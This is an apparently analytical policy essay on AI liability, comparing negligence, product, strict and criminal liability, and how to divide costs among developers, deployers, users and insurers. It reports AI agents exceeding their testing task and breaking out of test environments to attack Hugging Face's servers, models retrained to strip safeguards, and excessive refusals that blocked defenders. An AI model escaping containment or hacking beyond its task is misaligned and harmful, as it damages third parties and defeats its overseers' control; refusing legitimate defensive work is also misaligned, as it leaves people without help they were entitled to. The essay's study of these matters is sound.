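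A discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn would go further for claimants. They would not have to prove that a better design existed if the one used was "manifestly unreasonable", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That could help when every developer uses the same unsafe method and claimants have no safer competitor to point to.

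The European Union has already chosen product liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider how it learns after sale. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the firm disclose evidence. If the firm refuses, the court presumes the product was defective.

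This deals well with the complaint that victims can't see inside a laboratory. However, the directive lets only individuals claim compensation, for injury and damage to private property and data. A pensioner whose home computer the worm wiped might have a claim, but Hugging Face, as a company, would not. National negligence laws still apply to harm outside the directive, so a comparison of Europe with America needs to cover both the directive and those laws.

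### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under this rule the court only needs to accept that the activity is abnormally dangerous and that its danger caused the harm. The claimant doesn't have to show carelessness or a defect. Storing explosives in a town is a standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity. To decide whether an activity qualifies, courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how much good it does.

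Few firms train frontier models, and the risks may be unusually large, so the category could fit. But Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks American courts are unlikely to apply it under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful, Axios reports. Courts are also slow to add new activities to it. His view seems right for the near future, so a legislator who wants strict liability should write it into a statute.

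The doctrine fits Hugging Face's case better than that of the worm's victims. OpenAI still controlled its agents when they attacked, much like someone whose explosives go off while still in their possession. Courts typically refuse to apply the doctrine to makers of dangerous goods once the goods have left their control. That limit would protect a developer whose model a criminal misused after release.

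Several bills would write strict liability into law, but they protect different people:

| Proposal | Who pays | Harm covered | Autonomous harm or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model state bill from the Future of Life Institute | Frontier developers | Catastrophic harm that a frontier model causes | Both, if the harm is large enough |
| Rhode Island H 5224 | Developers of covered models | Injuries to people who were not using the model, under set conditions | Depends on those conditions |
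| New Jersey A5607 | Anyone who makes a chatbot available | Injuries to the chatbot's user | Mainly faulty or harmful answers |
| Institute for Law & AI's recommendation | Developers and some deployers | Attacks on critical infrastructure and harm from weapons of mass destruction | Aimed at misuse |

The Future of Life Institute's model state bill (2026) would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. Because it covers release, the bill avoids the problem of goods that have left the maker's hands. But a breach the size of Hugging Face's would probably be too small to count as a catastrophe, so the firm that came closest to causing one would not face liability under the bill until something worse happened.

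The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) applies strict liability when a model harms people who were not using it, whom the market protects least. New Jersey's bill would instead make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users, however much care the providers took, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. The case for this is stronger when the user is a distressed teenager, who is in no position to judge the product, than when the user is a company drafting invoices.

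Malicious users often have too little money to compensate their victims, so the Institute for Law & AI proposes that the firms best able to prevent the worst attacks should pay for the damage. For example, the worm's victims would receive compensation if it had shut down a power grid, but perhaps not if it had wiped office computers.

Weil argues for setting strict liability by statute, partly because a court can't announce its policy before it has a case. Without a statute, a developer deciding today how carefully to train a model would have to guess what judges might do years from now. He would also allow punitive damages for risks too large for anyone to insure.

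### Criminal liability

A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious crimes, a guilty state of mind. That works for ordinary misuse, because the criminal who wrote the worm meant to do damage, and a court can punish him if the police find him.

The developer is much harder to prosecute. Florida prosecutors are investigating whether ChatGPT helped a student accused of a mass shooting at his university. The state's attorney general said a person who gave the same answers as ChatGPT would face a murder charge, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. A chatbot can't stand trial, and prosecutors would have to show that somebody at OpenAI had the state of mind the crime requires.

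The same problem arises under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Its central offences require someone to access a computer intentionally without authority, or to damage one intentionally. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. When an agent carries out a hack that would send a person to prison, there may therefore be nobody who is guilty of a crime. Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over conduct that breaks it, and the Act bars suits over the negligent design of software.

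In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap. According to MeriTalk, anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would be liable under the existing Act. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop such conduct.

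OpenAI would have trouble denying knowledge in the Hugging Face case, because it was testing hacking ability at the time. The case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. This is also the main question in negligence law, but the bill adds the threat of prison. If the worm's author had used an agent with known hacking skills, a court would also ask whether the agent's developer had reasonable safeguards against misuse.

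A knowledge requirement on its own would reward a firm for not testing its models. The phrase "reason to know" reduces that danger, since a developer can't easily claim it didn't know its model could hack when its competitors' models all can. But prosecutors will need a clear account of what a reasonable safeguard is before they can convince a jury. If years pass with serious incidents and no charges, executives will conclude that they are unlikely to be prosecuted.

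Criminal liability has an advantage over any damages rule because executives can go to prison even when their company is bankrupt and can't pay what it owes. Murphy says the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". But the same threat could make staff reluctant to report what went wrong, so it suits reckless decisions better than honest mistakes.

### The $150m precaution under two rules

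The hypothetical developer with $20bn turned down a precaution that would halve the 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident. Because it faced strict liability, it would expect to lose $100m a year even with the precaution.

A negligence rule can lead to the opposite decision. The precaution prevents $500m of harm for $150m, so a court should find the firm careless if it leaves the precaution out. The firm then expects to lose $200m a year, whereas if it takes the precaution, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing even if an accident happens. Spending $150m avoids the $200m loss, so the firm buys the precaution.

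The firm would buy the precaution under negligence if it had more than $15bn in assets, but under strict liability only if it had more than $30bn. Negligence sounds like the weaker rule, yet it gives better incentives to firms with assets between $15bn and $30bn, which is a fairly large range.

This result depends on courts noticing what the firm failed to do. If they discovered the omission after only half of accidents, the firm would expect to lose $100m and would not spend $150m to avoid that. It would buy the precaution only if courts discovered the omission after more than three-quarters of accidents. A few wrong verdicts against careful firms matter less, because the firm would still buy the precaution as long as courts blamed it for fewer than half of the accidents that happened despite its care.

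Causation is also a problem. Half of the accidents would have happened even with the precaution. If courts could identify those accidents and awarded nothing for them, the firm's expected bill without the precaution would fall to $100m, and the advantage of a negligence rule would disappear. American claimants also normally have to show that the carelessness more likely than not caused their injury. A precaution that prevents exactly half of accidents falls just short of that test, so a judge who applied it strictly might award nothing for any of the accidents.

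| Rule | Saving for a firm with $20bn | Saving for a firm with $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, and the court always finds the omission and blames it | $200m: buys | $1bn: buys |
| Negligence, and the court finds the omission half the time | $100m: does not buy | $500m: buys |
| Negligence, with damages only for accidents the precaution would have stopped | $100m: does not buy | $500m: buys |
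| Strict liability | $100m: does not buy | $500m: buys |

A negligence rule needs help from legislators to work as well as it does in the first row. Statutes can list the precautions that reasonable care requires, make firms keep records, and presume that a missing precaution caused the harm unless the firm proves otherwise. Audits can supply some of the evidence. These details hardly affect this decision for the firm with $100bn.

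### Where strict liability does better

A court can check whether a developer installed a monitor, but it will struggle to judge whether engineers spent enough time looking for a safer way to train the model. Under negligence, a firm that has taken every precaution a court can check gains no further protection from liability by spending more on the others.

Suppose the firm with $100bn has bought the $150m precaution, and another $40m a year of careful work would cut the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.4%. That work prevents $100m of expected harm a year. Under negligence, the firm saves nothing by doing the work if no court would notice its absence. Under strict liability, it saves the full $100m, so it does the work. Strict liability therefore gives the firm a financial reason to find precautions that nobody else has thought of, which matters while AI safety methods are still immature.

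The firm with $20bn would save only $20m from the same work and wouldn't do that work under either rule. Strict liability rewards hidden care only in proportion to what the firm can pay.

Negligence also does little to limit how much a firm deploys. Courts ask whether the firm tested and monitored its agents properly, but rarely whether it should have run fewer of them. Suppose the $100bn firm has a service that earns $300m a year after paying for every reasonable precaution, but still carries a 0.5% annual chance of the $100bn accident. The expected harm is $500m a year. A careful firm would still run the service under negligence, because it would keep the $300m and not be liable for the accident. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $200m a year, so it would shrink the service or wait until it had made the agents safer.

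The strongest argument for strict liability in AI is that it makes developers count outsiders' losses when they decide whether an activity is worth the risk. If experts don't yet know how to make a powerful agent reliably safe, a large risk remains even when the developer takes reasonable care.

A regulator can get an early idea of which liability rule it needs by studying incidents. If in most of them the firm skipped a known precaution, as OpenAI did in several of its mistakes in July, a negligence rule with clear duties will address much of the problem. If incidents keep happening at firms that did everything experts recommended, only strict liability or a limit on deployment will reduce them.

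### Whether liability changes behaviour

All of this assumes that firms respond to the threat of damages. No one can test that against AI disasters yet, but there is some evidence from other industries.

*The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) studied five American states that capped malpractice damages for non-economic losses, such as pain and suffering, between 2003 and 2005. It used hospital records to compare changes in avoidable harm, such as infections after surgery, with those in states that had not introduced caps. Patient safety gradually got worse in the five states relative to the others.

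This is good evidence that cutting liability can reduce care. It does not test strict liability, because doctors were liable for negligence both before and after the caps. Hospitals also face claims every year and can learn from them, whereas an AI developer may operate for decades without a disaster. The slow decline suggests that a new AI liability law might also take years to change habits.

Evidence from toxic waste bears more directly on the choice between rules. Some American states held polluters strictly liable for cleaning up hazardous sites, while others required proof of negligence. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared accidental releases of pollution across the two groups. It tried to correct for the bias that would arise because states with serious pollution may be more likely to adopt strict liability. The results were consistent with the idea that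 strict liability had led firms to leave riskier processes to smaller companies, which had less to lose.

A large AI developer could likewise hire a startup to run dangerous tests, or give the work to a thinly funded subsidiary. If a strict liability law passes and the riskiest work then moves to firms with few assets, the law has changed who takes the risk without making anyone more careful.

Calo is fairly optimistic about negligence, which he says has already pushed companies towards stronger testing and controls in computer security. This is expert judgement, which is less persuasive than a measured effect. The studies that found extra liability did little to make products safer are a poor guide to harm to strangers, where liability can help more.

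The evidence supports using liability, but it doesn't show that strict liability works better than negligence for AI. The case for strict liability over negligence is based mainly on theory, including the arithmetic above.

Slow litigation weakens either rule. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a claim can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that most viable claims settle first.

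### Liability and innovation

Some people who dislike regulation support liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, even though the president has repeatedly rejected new rules for AI. Liability is attractive because officials don't have to know which precautions work. Firms choose their own and pay if they choose badly. According to MeriTalk, Hawley calls the principle "if you break it, you pay for it".

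Courts have some advantages over a regulator. They can judge each case as the technology changes, and an industry finds it harder to win over judges in fifty states than one agency. But van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Liability depends on a harmed person who can trace the loss and a firm that can pay for it, and after the worst disasters there may be neither. Putting liability first makes sense as a stopgap, but it doesn't justify delaying safety duties for the most dangerous systems.

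Critics on the other side think liability itself goes too far. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* argues that the AI LEAD Act would make developers spend time and money on caution that they could spend on keeping America's lead. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Joni Ernst said that the country must keep innovating and not fall behind China. Hyperdimensional argues that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers all had some protection from liability, and that software grew quickly partly because its makers were so hard to sue.

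This argument has some merit. The benefits of AI also reach people who don't pay for them, and a developer that bears every cost but collects only part of the benefit will do too little. If the earlier service, which earns $300m and carries $500m of expected harm, is also worth $400m a year to the public beyond what customers pay, society gains $200m from it overall. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $200m and would drop the service. A negligence rule would let a careful developer go ahead.

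The objection is much weaker against a negligence rule, which requires only precautions worth more than they cost. If a developer says that even a negligence rule would ruin it, its business probably depends on other people bearing the losses it causes. Legislators could address the problem of public benefits more directly by paying for research or useful services, without excusing firms from liability for the damage they do.

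The historical examples also support a narrower conclusion than critics draw. US rocket companies need a licence and normally have to carry insurance before the government takes on part of the risk. US Covid vaccines went through trials and regulatory review, and there is a public fund for people they injured. A law that protected AI developers from lawsuits without requiring a licence or insurance, or providing a fund for victims, would be more generous than either of these arrangements.

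Chinese and other foreign developers that sell in America would face the same rule for harm there. But while a court can seize an American company's assets, it may get nothing from a foreign firm that has no office in the country and releases its model as a free download. In that part of the market, strict liability would put American developers at a real disadvantage, but it is less clear that this would slow them overall. Hugging Face is an AI company too, and fear of malfunctions already makes some business customers slower to use AI.

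Illinois Senate Bill 3444 is a far-reaching answer to the innovation objection. A developer would not be liable for the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or for at least $1bn of property damage, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish detailed safety plans. CBS News reports that OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

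In the $150m example, such a shield could remove the incentive. A developer that carelessly but not recklessly left out the precaution would owe nothing for a $100bn accident, so buying the precaution wouldn't reduce its liability. Because the bill would leave ordinary negligence in place for smaller accidents, a developer would have more reason to prevent a $500m accident than a $100bn one.

### Combining the rules

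A legislator can use different rules for different harms. Negligence suits most harm from AI, provided the law spells out some duties and gives claimants access to the firm's records. Product liability helps injured customers and other individuals, and the European rule on evidence is worth copying. Strict liability is easiest to justify for harm to strangers from the most powerful systems, where a large risk remains even when developers are careful. Criminal penalties are appropriate for executives who knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

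Strict liability needs adjusting for firms that can't pay in full. One option is to cap what a firm owes if it can prove that it took reasonable care. Suppose the developer with $20bn would owe at most $5bn after an accident if it had bought the precaution, but would lose all $20bn if it hadn't. With the precaution, it would spend $150m and expect to lose another $25m, or $175m a year in total. Without the precaution, it would expect to lose $200m a year. It would therefore buy the precaution, as it would under any cap below $10bn.

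The same cap would be a mistake for the firm with $100bn, which would buy the precaution without it. Under the cap, the hidden work would cost the firm $40m and save it only $5m, and the firm would have much less reason to hold back a dangerous service. Full strict liability is better for firms that large. For smaller firms, the alternative to a cap is to require insurance or other funds, so that the threat of paying is real.

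## Divide liability between developers, deployers and users

Several parties can often prevent the same accident, so legislators have to decide which of them pays. The usual test, from the economics of accidents, places the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that when several parties can each reduce the harm, any party without liability will do too little. Liability also won't influence a party that can't pay its share.

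The test is harder to apply to AI because, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out, nobody in the chain has all the relevant knowledge. Users know best how they will use a system, but they may not know about weaknesses that the developer has found.

### How to set the shares

Suppose an accountancy firm, the deployer, uses an AI agent to handle payments, with a 4% chance each year of an error that costs outsiders $50m. For $300,000 a year, the firm can narrow the agent's permissions, which cuts the risk by two percentage points and prevents $1m of expected harm. For the same amount, the developer can adapt the agent to ask before it moves money, which cuts the risk by one point and prevents $500,000 of expected harm. Both precautions are worth buying because each prevents more expected harm than it costs.

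If each party pays half the damages, the deployer's precaution saves it $500,000, which is enough to justify buying it, but the developer's saves only $250,000, which is not. The deployer's precaution pays for itself if the deployer bears at least 30% of the loss, and the developer's if the developer bears at least 60%. Both parties therefore have reason to take precautions if the deployer pays 35% and the developer 65%. The developer would then pay more even though its precaution prevents less harm, which a court dividing damages by fault might not accept.

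Sometimes no split of the loss gives both parties enough incentive to take precautions. If the developer's precaution cost $400,000, the developer would need to bear 80% of the loss, and the two parties' minimum shares would add up to 110%. A negligence rule can solve this problem if it makes a party that skips a reasonable precaution pay for the whole loss and a careful party pay nothing.

Victims shouldn't have to work out each party's share of liability. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) describes how hard that would be if one company supplied the data, another trained the model, a third adapted it and a fourth deployed it. It suggests following American toxic waste cleanup law, which puts the burden of proof on the contributors. This seems sensible for AI because the firms hold the logs.

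Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect full damages from any one responsible firm, which then has to recover the other firms' shares from them. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would allow this throughout a frontier AI model's supply chain. This rule protects victims well, but a rich developer may end up paying for a careless deployer that has no money. If developers start refusing to supply small firms with good safety records, the rule may be too harsh.

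### A user who means harm

The criminal who wrote the computer worm should pay first, because he could have prevented the damage at no expense by not writing it. However, he probably can't pay much. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) summarises earlier work by Hay and Spier on this problem. If users can pay in full and everyone can see how safe the product is, making only the users liable gives the right incentives. If users can't pay, charging the manufacturer for the shortfall may help. Under that rule, if the worm did $5m of damage and the criminal had $50,000, the developer would owe the remaining $4.95m.

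Developers can reply that gun makers aren't normally liable for shootings. Since 2005, US federal law has barred most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products, with exceptions such as for a dealer who supplies someone likely to be dangerous. The argument for this protection is that the criminal chose to misuse a lawful product and the maker had no control over him. Developers can make the same argument when a criminal misuses a lawful model that helps many honest programmers.

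A gun maker loses control of a gun when it sells it, which weakens the comparison. A developer that runs a model on its own servers still handles every request, so it can refuse one, notice a suspicious pattern or close the account.

A developer should therefore not be liable for a user's crime if a determined user got past reasonable safeguards, or if the model gave only the sort of help that anyone could find with a search engine. But the developer should be liable if it ignored warnings about that user, or if its model readily did what competitors' models refuse to do.

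American courts may soon have to consider how to divide liability between developers, deployers and users. By November 2026, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that it coached people to hurt or kill others, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

If developers had to pay for every crime, they would refuse more borderline requests, including those from people defending against attacks, as happened to Hugging Face in July. A regulator can look for both excessive refusals and slow responses to misuse by sampling refused requests and checking how long accounts stay open after a serious warning.

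### A deployer that grants excessive permissions

Suppose a bank lets its AI customer-service agent change any customer's records when the job only requires reading them. The bank can correct this cheaply and knows what the records are worth, so it should bear most of any resulting loss. The European think tank interface proposes explicit standards of care for how users configure agents. Under such a standard, a court could compare the permissions the bank granted with those the task needed.

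The developer should share liability if it made broad permissions the default or concealed a known fault. Some risks are also easier to control in the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reproduces sensitive training data. Limiting this once, in the model, is more reliable than having every firm that builds on the model add its own safeguard.

Liability can also fall on the wrong person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that the human who approves an agent's last step is exposed to liability, while whoever designed the faulty memory or search component is not. A bank clerk who approves 400 of an agent's payments a day can't examine each one properly. The bank should be liable for giving the clerk that job, and the designer for the fault.

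Logue argues in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that the threat of loss does little to make ordinary consumers careful, partly because their health and disability insurers don't charge more for using risky AI products. This is a good reason to hold companies liable for most accidental physical harm from the consumer AI products they sell.

### An agent that exceeds its task in the developer's own tests

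OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user in the July attack on Hugging Face, so nobody else in the chain could share the loss. On 16 November 2026, California sued the company over its testing. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleged, OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

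An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press. This is a weak defence on foreseeability, since a danger known across the industry is easier to foresee, but it could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry.

English law also places liability on people or companies. A draft statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which advises on how the law applies to new technology, starts from the position that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*.

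California is suing for public nuisance and unfair business practices. It wants a court to change OpenAI's conduct, take any profits from the alleged misconduct and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). These remedies would not compensate Hugging Face for its clean-up. California also says in its complaint that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Other ways of counting could produce a much larger sum, and no court has yet ruled on the claims.

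Liability is harder to divide when an outside tester is involved. In Anthropic's case, an evaluation partner misconfigured the test environment. The partner could easily have corrected the settings, but Anthropic could also have checked that the environment was closed before starting. A small testing firm may not be able to pay for the damage from a serious break-in, so the developer should owe the victim the full amount and recover what it can from the tester.

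Victims can take precautions too, and courts often reduce damages when a victim was careless. A reduction would be hard to justify for the flaw OpenAI's agents exploited, because nobody had known about it.

### A modified open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. Suppose a startup retrains such a model to stop refusing criminal requests, and a fraudster then uses it.

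*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* argues that removing a model's safeguards should reduce the developer's liability and increase that of the deployer or user. The paper is discussing models that customers access through the developer's own service, but the same reasoning could apply to models accessed in other ways. The Future of Life Institute's bill would likewise stop treating the developer as the manufacturer once a third party had substantially altered the model. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the EU's AI Act and takes on the provider's duties.

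The objection to ending a developer's liability after any substantial alteration is that developers know people will try to remove the safeguards. Under that rule, a model with flimsy safeguards would carry less legal risk than one with sturdy ones. A court should ask whether the startup added the dangerous ability or only removed the safeguards that blocked it. If the original model could already write the worm, the developer contributed to the harm by publishing the model. The startup should bear most of the loss if it taught the model to hack.

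A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so its main chance to prevent harm is before release. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how liability should vary with a period of exclusive access before wider release. In one of its main cases, full liability is best if that period is long enough. When delay has large drawbacks, a shorter period with partial liability can be better. A more gradual release therefore doesn't always justify a lower share of liability.

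### Tsoy's model of a supplier and its customers

Developers and deployers also bargain, which can change who ends up paying for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that use it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the paper's main model, only the agencies are penalised for such errors, through fines or lost reputation.

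The parties act in this order:

1. The supplier decides how much to invest in the model's safety.
2. Each agency bargains with the supplier over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much extra safety training to do itself.
4. The agencies compete by choosing how much to sell.

At every step, each party tries to make the most profit, given what has already happened and what it expects to follow.

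The cost of errors per sale is *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β, where *n* is the amount of safety data the supplier uses and *k* is the amount the agency adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data suits an agency's needs less well than the agency's own data. The exponent β sets how quickly errors fall as the data grows, and *b* sets how much they cost.

Each agency has a target level of safety and does whatever work the supplier has left undone. When the supplier invests more, the agencies invest less, but total safety never falls.

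The supplier may underinvest because it pays the whole cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit through fees. Suppose that $25m of work by the supplier saves each of ten agencies $5m. If bargaining gives the supplier half of the $50m saving, it only breaks even. If $6.25m of work would save each agency $2.5m, the supplier would receive $12.5m and gain $6.25m after costs, so it chooses the smaller investment. The industry's net gain is then $18.75m, compared with $25m from the larger investment.

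The agencies would gain by pooling their money to pay for more work, but they negotiate separately. Tsoy finds that suppliers invest more under subscriptions than under charges for each unit of text, which discourage customers from using the model.

In this example the chatbots are equally safe either way, because the agencies make up the difference at greater expense. If the supplier underinvests, the product becomes less safe only once they have stopped adding work, which can happen in a large market where the supplier's model already exceeds the agencies' targets.

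The agencies tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer errors has lower costs and can take customers from the others. Those customers add to its own profit but not to the industry's. Under the model's formulas, a small cut in costs is worth about 3.7 times as much to the agency as to the industry when five agencies sell very similar services (a similarity of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1).

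This doesn't mean the agencies are too careful, because the industry's profit excludes the benefit to customers and the model's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that errors cause them. Tougher competition can also reduce safety by leaving the agencies with less profit to invest.

A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either the supplier's model or the finished chatbot. A minimum for the chatbot has no effect if it is below the agencies' own target. If it is above their target, the agencies must do more, and the supplier may do more as well. A minimum for the supplier's model may just move work from the agencies to the supplier. That can save the industry money, but the chatbots become safer only if the supplier's contribution exceeds the agencies' target.

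In this model, minimum levels never reduce safety as long as everyone stays in the market. If they are too strict, agencies may stop using AI or the supplier may leave. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one supplier and one customer, weak rules could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the different result to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining.

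The model covers routine errors, which become rarer with more training data. It does not cover catastrophes or sudden changes in which some firms drive others out of business. It assumes that firms are similar and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. It is useful for analysing bad advice from chatbots but is of very little use for analysing an agent that attacks a stranger's servers.

### When dividing liability makes a difference

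An appendix extends the model to make the supplier liable for accidents as well as its customers. In this version, if a regulator divides the existing liability between them, neither safety nor profit changes, because the supplier raises its fees to recover what it expects to pay. Adding new liability usually improves safety when training can prevent most errors. If most errors are unavoidable, the extra cost can leave both the supplier and its customers with less money for safety.

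This is an important challenge to dividing liability at all, but it depends on customers being able to see what the supplier has done and bargain over it. De Chiara and colleagues reach a different result because the customers in their analysis can't see how much a developer has invested in accuracy.

They consider an expert, such as a surgeon, who uses an AI tool to decide whether to do something risky. The tool sometimes hallucinates, meaning that it gives a plausible answer with no sound basis. The surgeon can pay to check the answer, but the check doesn't catch every hallucination. Their results for harm to a third party depend on who is liable:

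| Who pays | Developer's investment in accuracy | Expert's checking |
|---|---|---|
| The expert | None | The right amount |
| The developer | Some, but less than ideal | Often too little, sometimes too much |
| The developer if the expert checked, otherwise the expert | Some, until the tool is so good that experts stop checking | Too much |
| Both, in fixed shares | More as the developer's share rises | Better as the expert's share rises |

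Their figures for one illustration show how strong these incentives can be. The surgeon gains $4,000 from an operation, but a mistake costs the patient $20,000 and the surgeon's reputation $4,000. Without the tool, the chance of harm is 30%. A check costs $200 and catches 80% of hallucinations. Suppose also that the tool has a sound basis for its answer 60% of the time and guesses otherwise.

When the tool recommends operating, the chance of harm is about 10%, and checking first cuts it to about 2%. A surgeon who is liable expects to make about $2,300 with the check and $1,700 without it, so the surgeon checks. If the developer is liable instead, the surgeon expects to make about $2,700 with the check and $3,600 without it, so the surgeon operates without checking.

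Making the expert liable is therefore useful while the tool is good enough to use but poor enough to need checking. As tools improve, the case for making the developer liable gets stronger. Legislators should expect to revise each party's share of liability, and could base revisions on how often experts' checks still find serious errors. If the tool's accuracy were public, the expert could pay more for a better one, and making the expert liable would give both parties the right incentives. Publishing reliable test results could therefore partly replace dividing liability between them.

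In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua find that when a firm decides how autonomous its product is, as with self-driving cars, making it pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can discourage too much autonomy. This can benefit society even if it slows research. Damages above the actual harm would also help in the accountancy example, where the two minimum shares added up to 110%. Total damages of $55m for a $50m loss would be just enough for both parties to break even on their precautions.

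Disasters are different because firms can't pay for them in full. In a later version of their paper, Chen and Hua conclude that rules limiting the risk can work better than liability when research targets extreme harm. In *Which Liability Laws for Robots?*, Langlais and Li (2025) find that the best combination of rules for a robot's maker and its user depends on the size of the market, and that using strict liability throughout is never best.

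These results are all theoretical. Legislators can use them to identify what they need to find out, but not to determine the right shares of liability to set in a statute.

### How contracts undo the division

The Future of Life Institute criticises developers for using contracts to shift liability onto businesses that can't test or fix the underlying model. An indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's legal losses, can shift the cost even after a court has divided the damages.

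Suppose a court makes the developer in the accountancy example pay $32.5m and the accountancy firm $17.5m. If their contract requires the firm to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the firm's use of the agent, the firm must repay the $32.5m and bears the whole $50m. The developer then saves nothing by making the agent ask before it moves money. A cap on what the developer owes the firm can have much the same effect. If the firm pays the victims first and the cap is a year's fees of $2m, it can recover only $2m from the developer.

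The accountancy firm could ask for a lower price in return, or insist that the developer adapt the agent. A large bank with its own engineers may be able to bargain this way, but a small firm that clicks to accept standard terms probably won't know what the risk is worth.

Suppliers can also indemnify their customers, as Microsoft did when it promised to defend them against copyright claims. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to preventing infringement. Microsoft's promise also shows that a supplier will accept liability to third parties when customers might otherwise refuse to buy. But a copyright indemnity doesn't cover a hacked server or an injured patient, so customers should check what else their contracts cover.

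These terms can't bind an injured person who never agreed to them. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI whatever terms OpenAI's customers had accepted, and a cap in the accountancy firm's contract wouldn't reduce what the victims could claim from the developer. The indemnity only determines whether the developer or the firm bears the loss afterwards. If the firm has only $10m, the developer can't recover more than that from it, and so still has a reason to be careful. The terms may bind an injured user who accepted them, subject to consumer law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive doesn't let firms use contracts to limit what they owe an injured person under its rules.

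To preserve this division of liability, legislators could bar developers from using contracts to pass on liability for their own negligence towards third parties. Businesses could still agree on who bears their own losses, such as those from a day's downtime. Even without such a law, large customers and insurers can compare a contract's indemnities and caps with the largest credible third-party claim, and check which company would pay it.

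## Make sure damages can be paid: insurance, compulsory cover and shared funds

If a court orders a developer to pay $100bn, victims can collect only what the developer has. Insurance can cover part of the shortfall. It can also make developers more careful, because an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to charge careless customers more.

However, insurance depends on liability. An insurer pays what its customer legally owes, so if the customer owes strangers nothing, the insurer has no reason to worry about harm to them. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a Californian panel whose draft had suggested that insurance could be enough on its own.

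### The $150m precaution with insurance

The hypothetical developer had $20bn to lose and turned down a $150m precaution that would have halved the 1% yearly chance of a $100bn accident. The precaution would have been worth its cost to the developer only with at least $30bn at stake, and insurance can supply the missing $10bn.

Suppose the law makes the developer buy $10bn of cover on top of its own money, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. The precaution would cut the annual premium from $100m (1% of $10bn) to $50m. That $50m saving, plus the $100m reduction in the developer's own expected losses, equals the precaution's $150m cost, so with slightly more cover the precaution would save the developer money overall.

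The developer wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would lose its whole $20bn in the accident with or without a policy. The premium would benefit the victims, not its owners. This is the basic case for making insurance compulsory.

A small policy makes almost no difference. If the developer had $50m of cover, the precaution would reduce its premium by $250,000 a year (0.5% of $50m). The developer would need to save another $50m a year to justify buying the precaution, which would take 200 policies of that size.

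Even the $10bn policy adds no incentive if the insurer can't tell whether the developer has installed the precaution, because the insurer then has to charge the same premium either way. Installing the precaution still saves the developer only $100m, so the developer still won't do it. Victims could collect $30bn instead of $20bn after an accident, but the accident would be just as likely.

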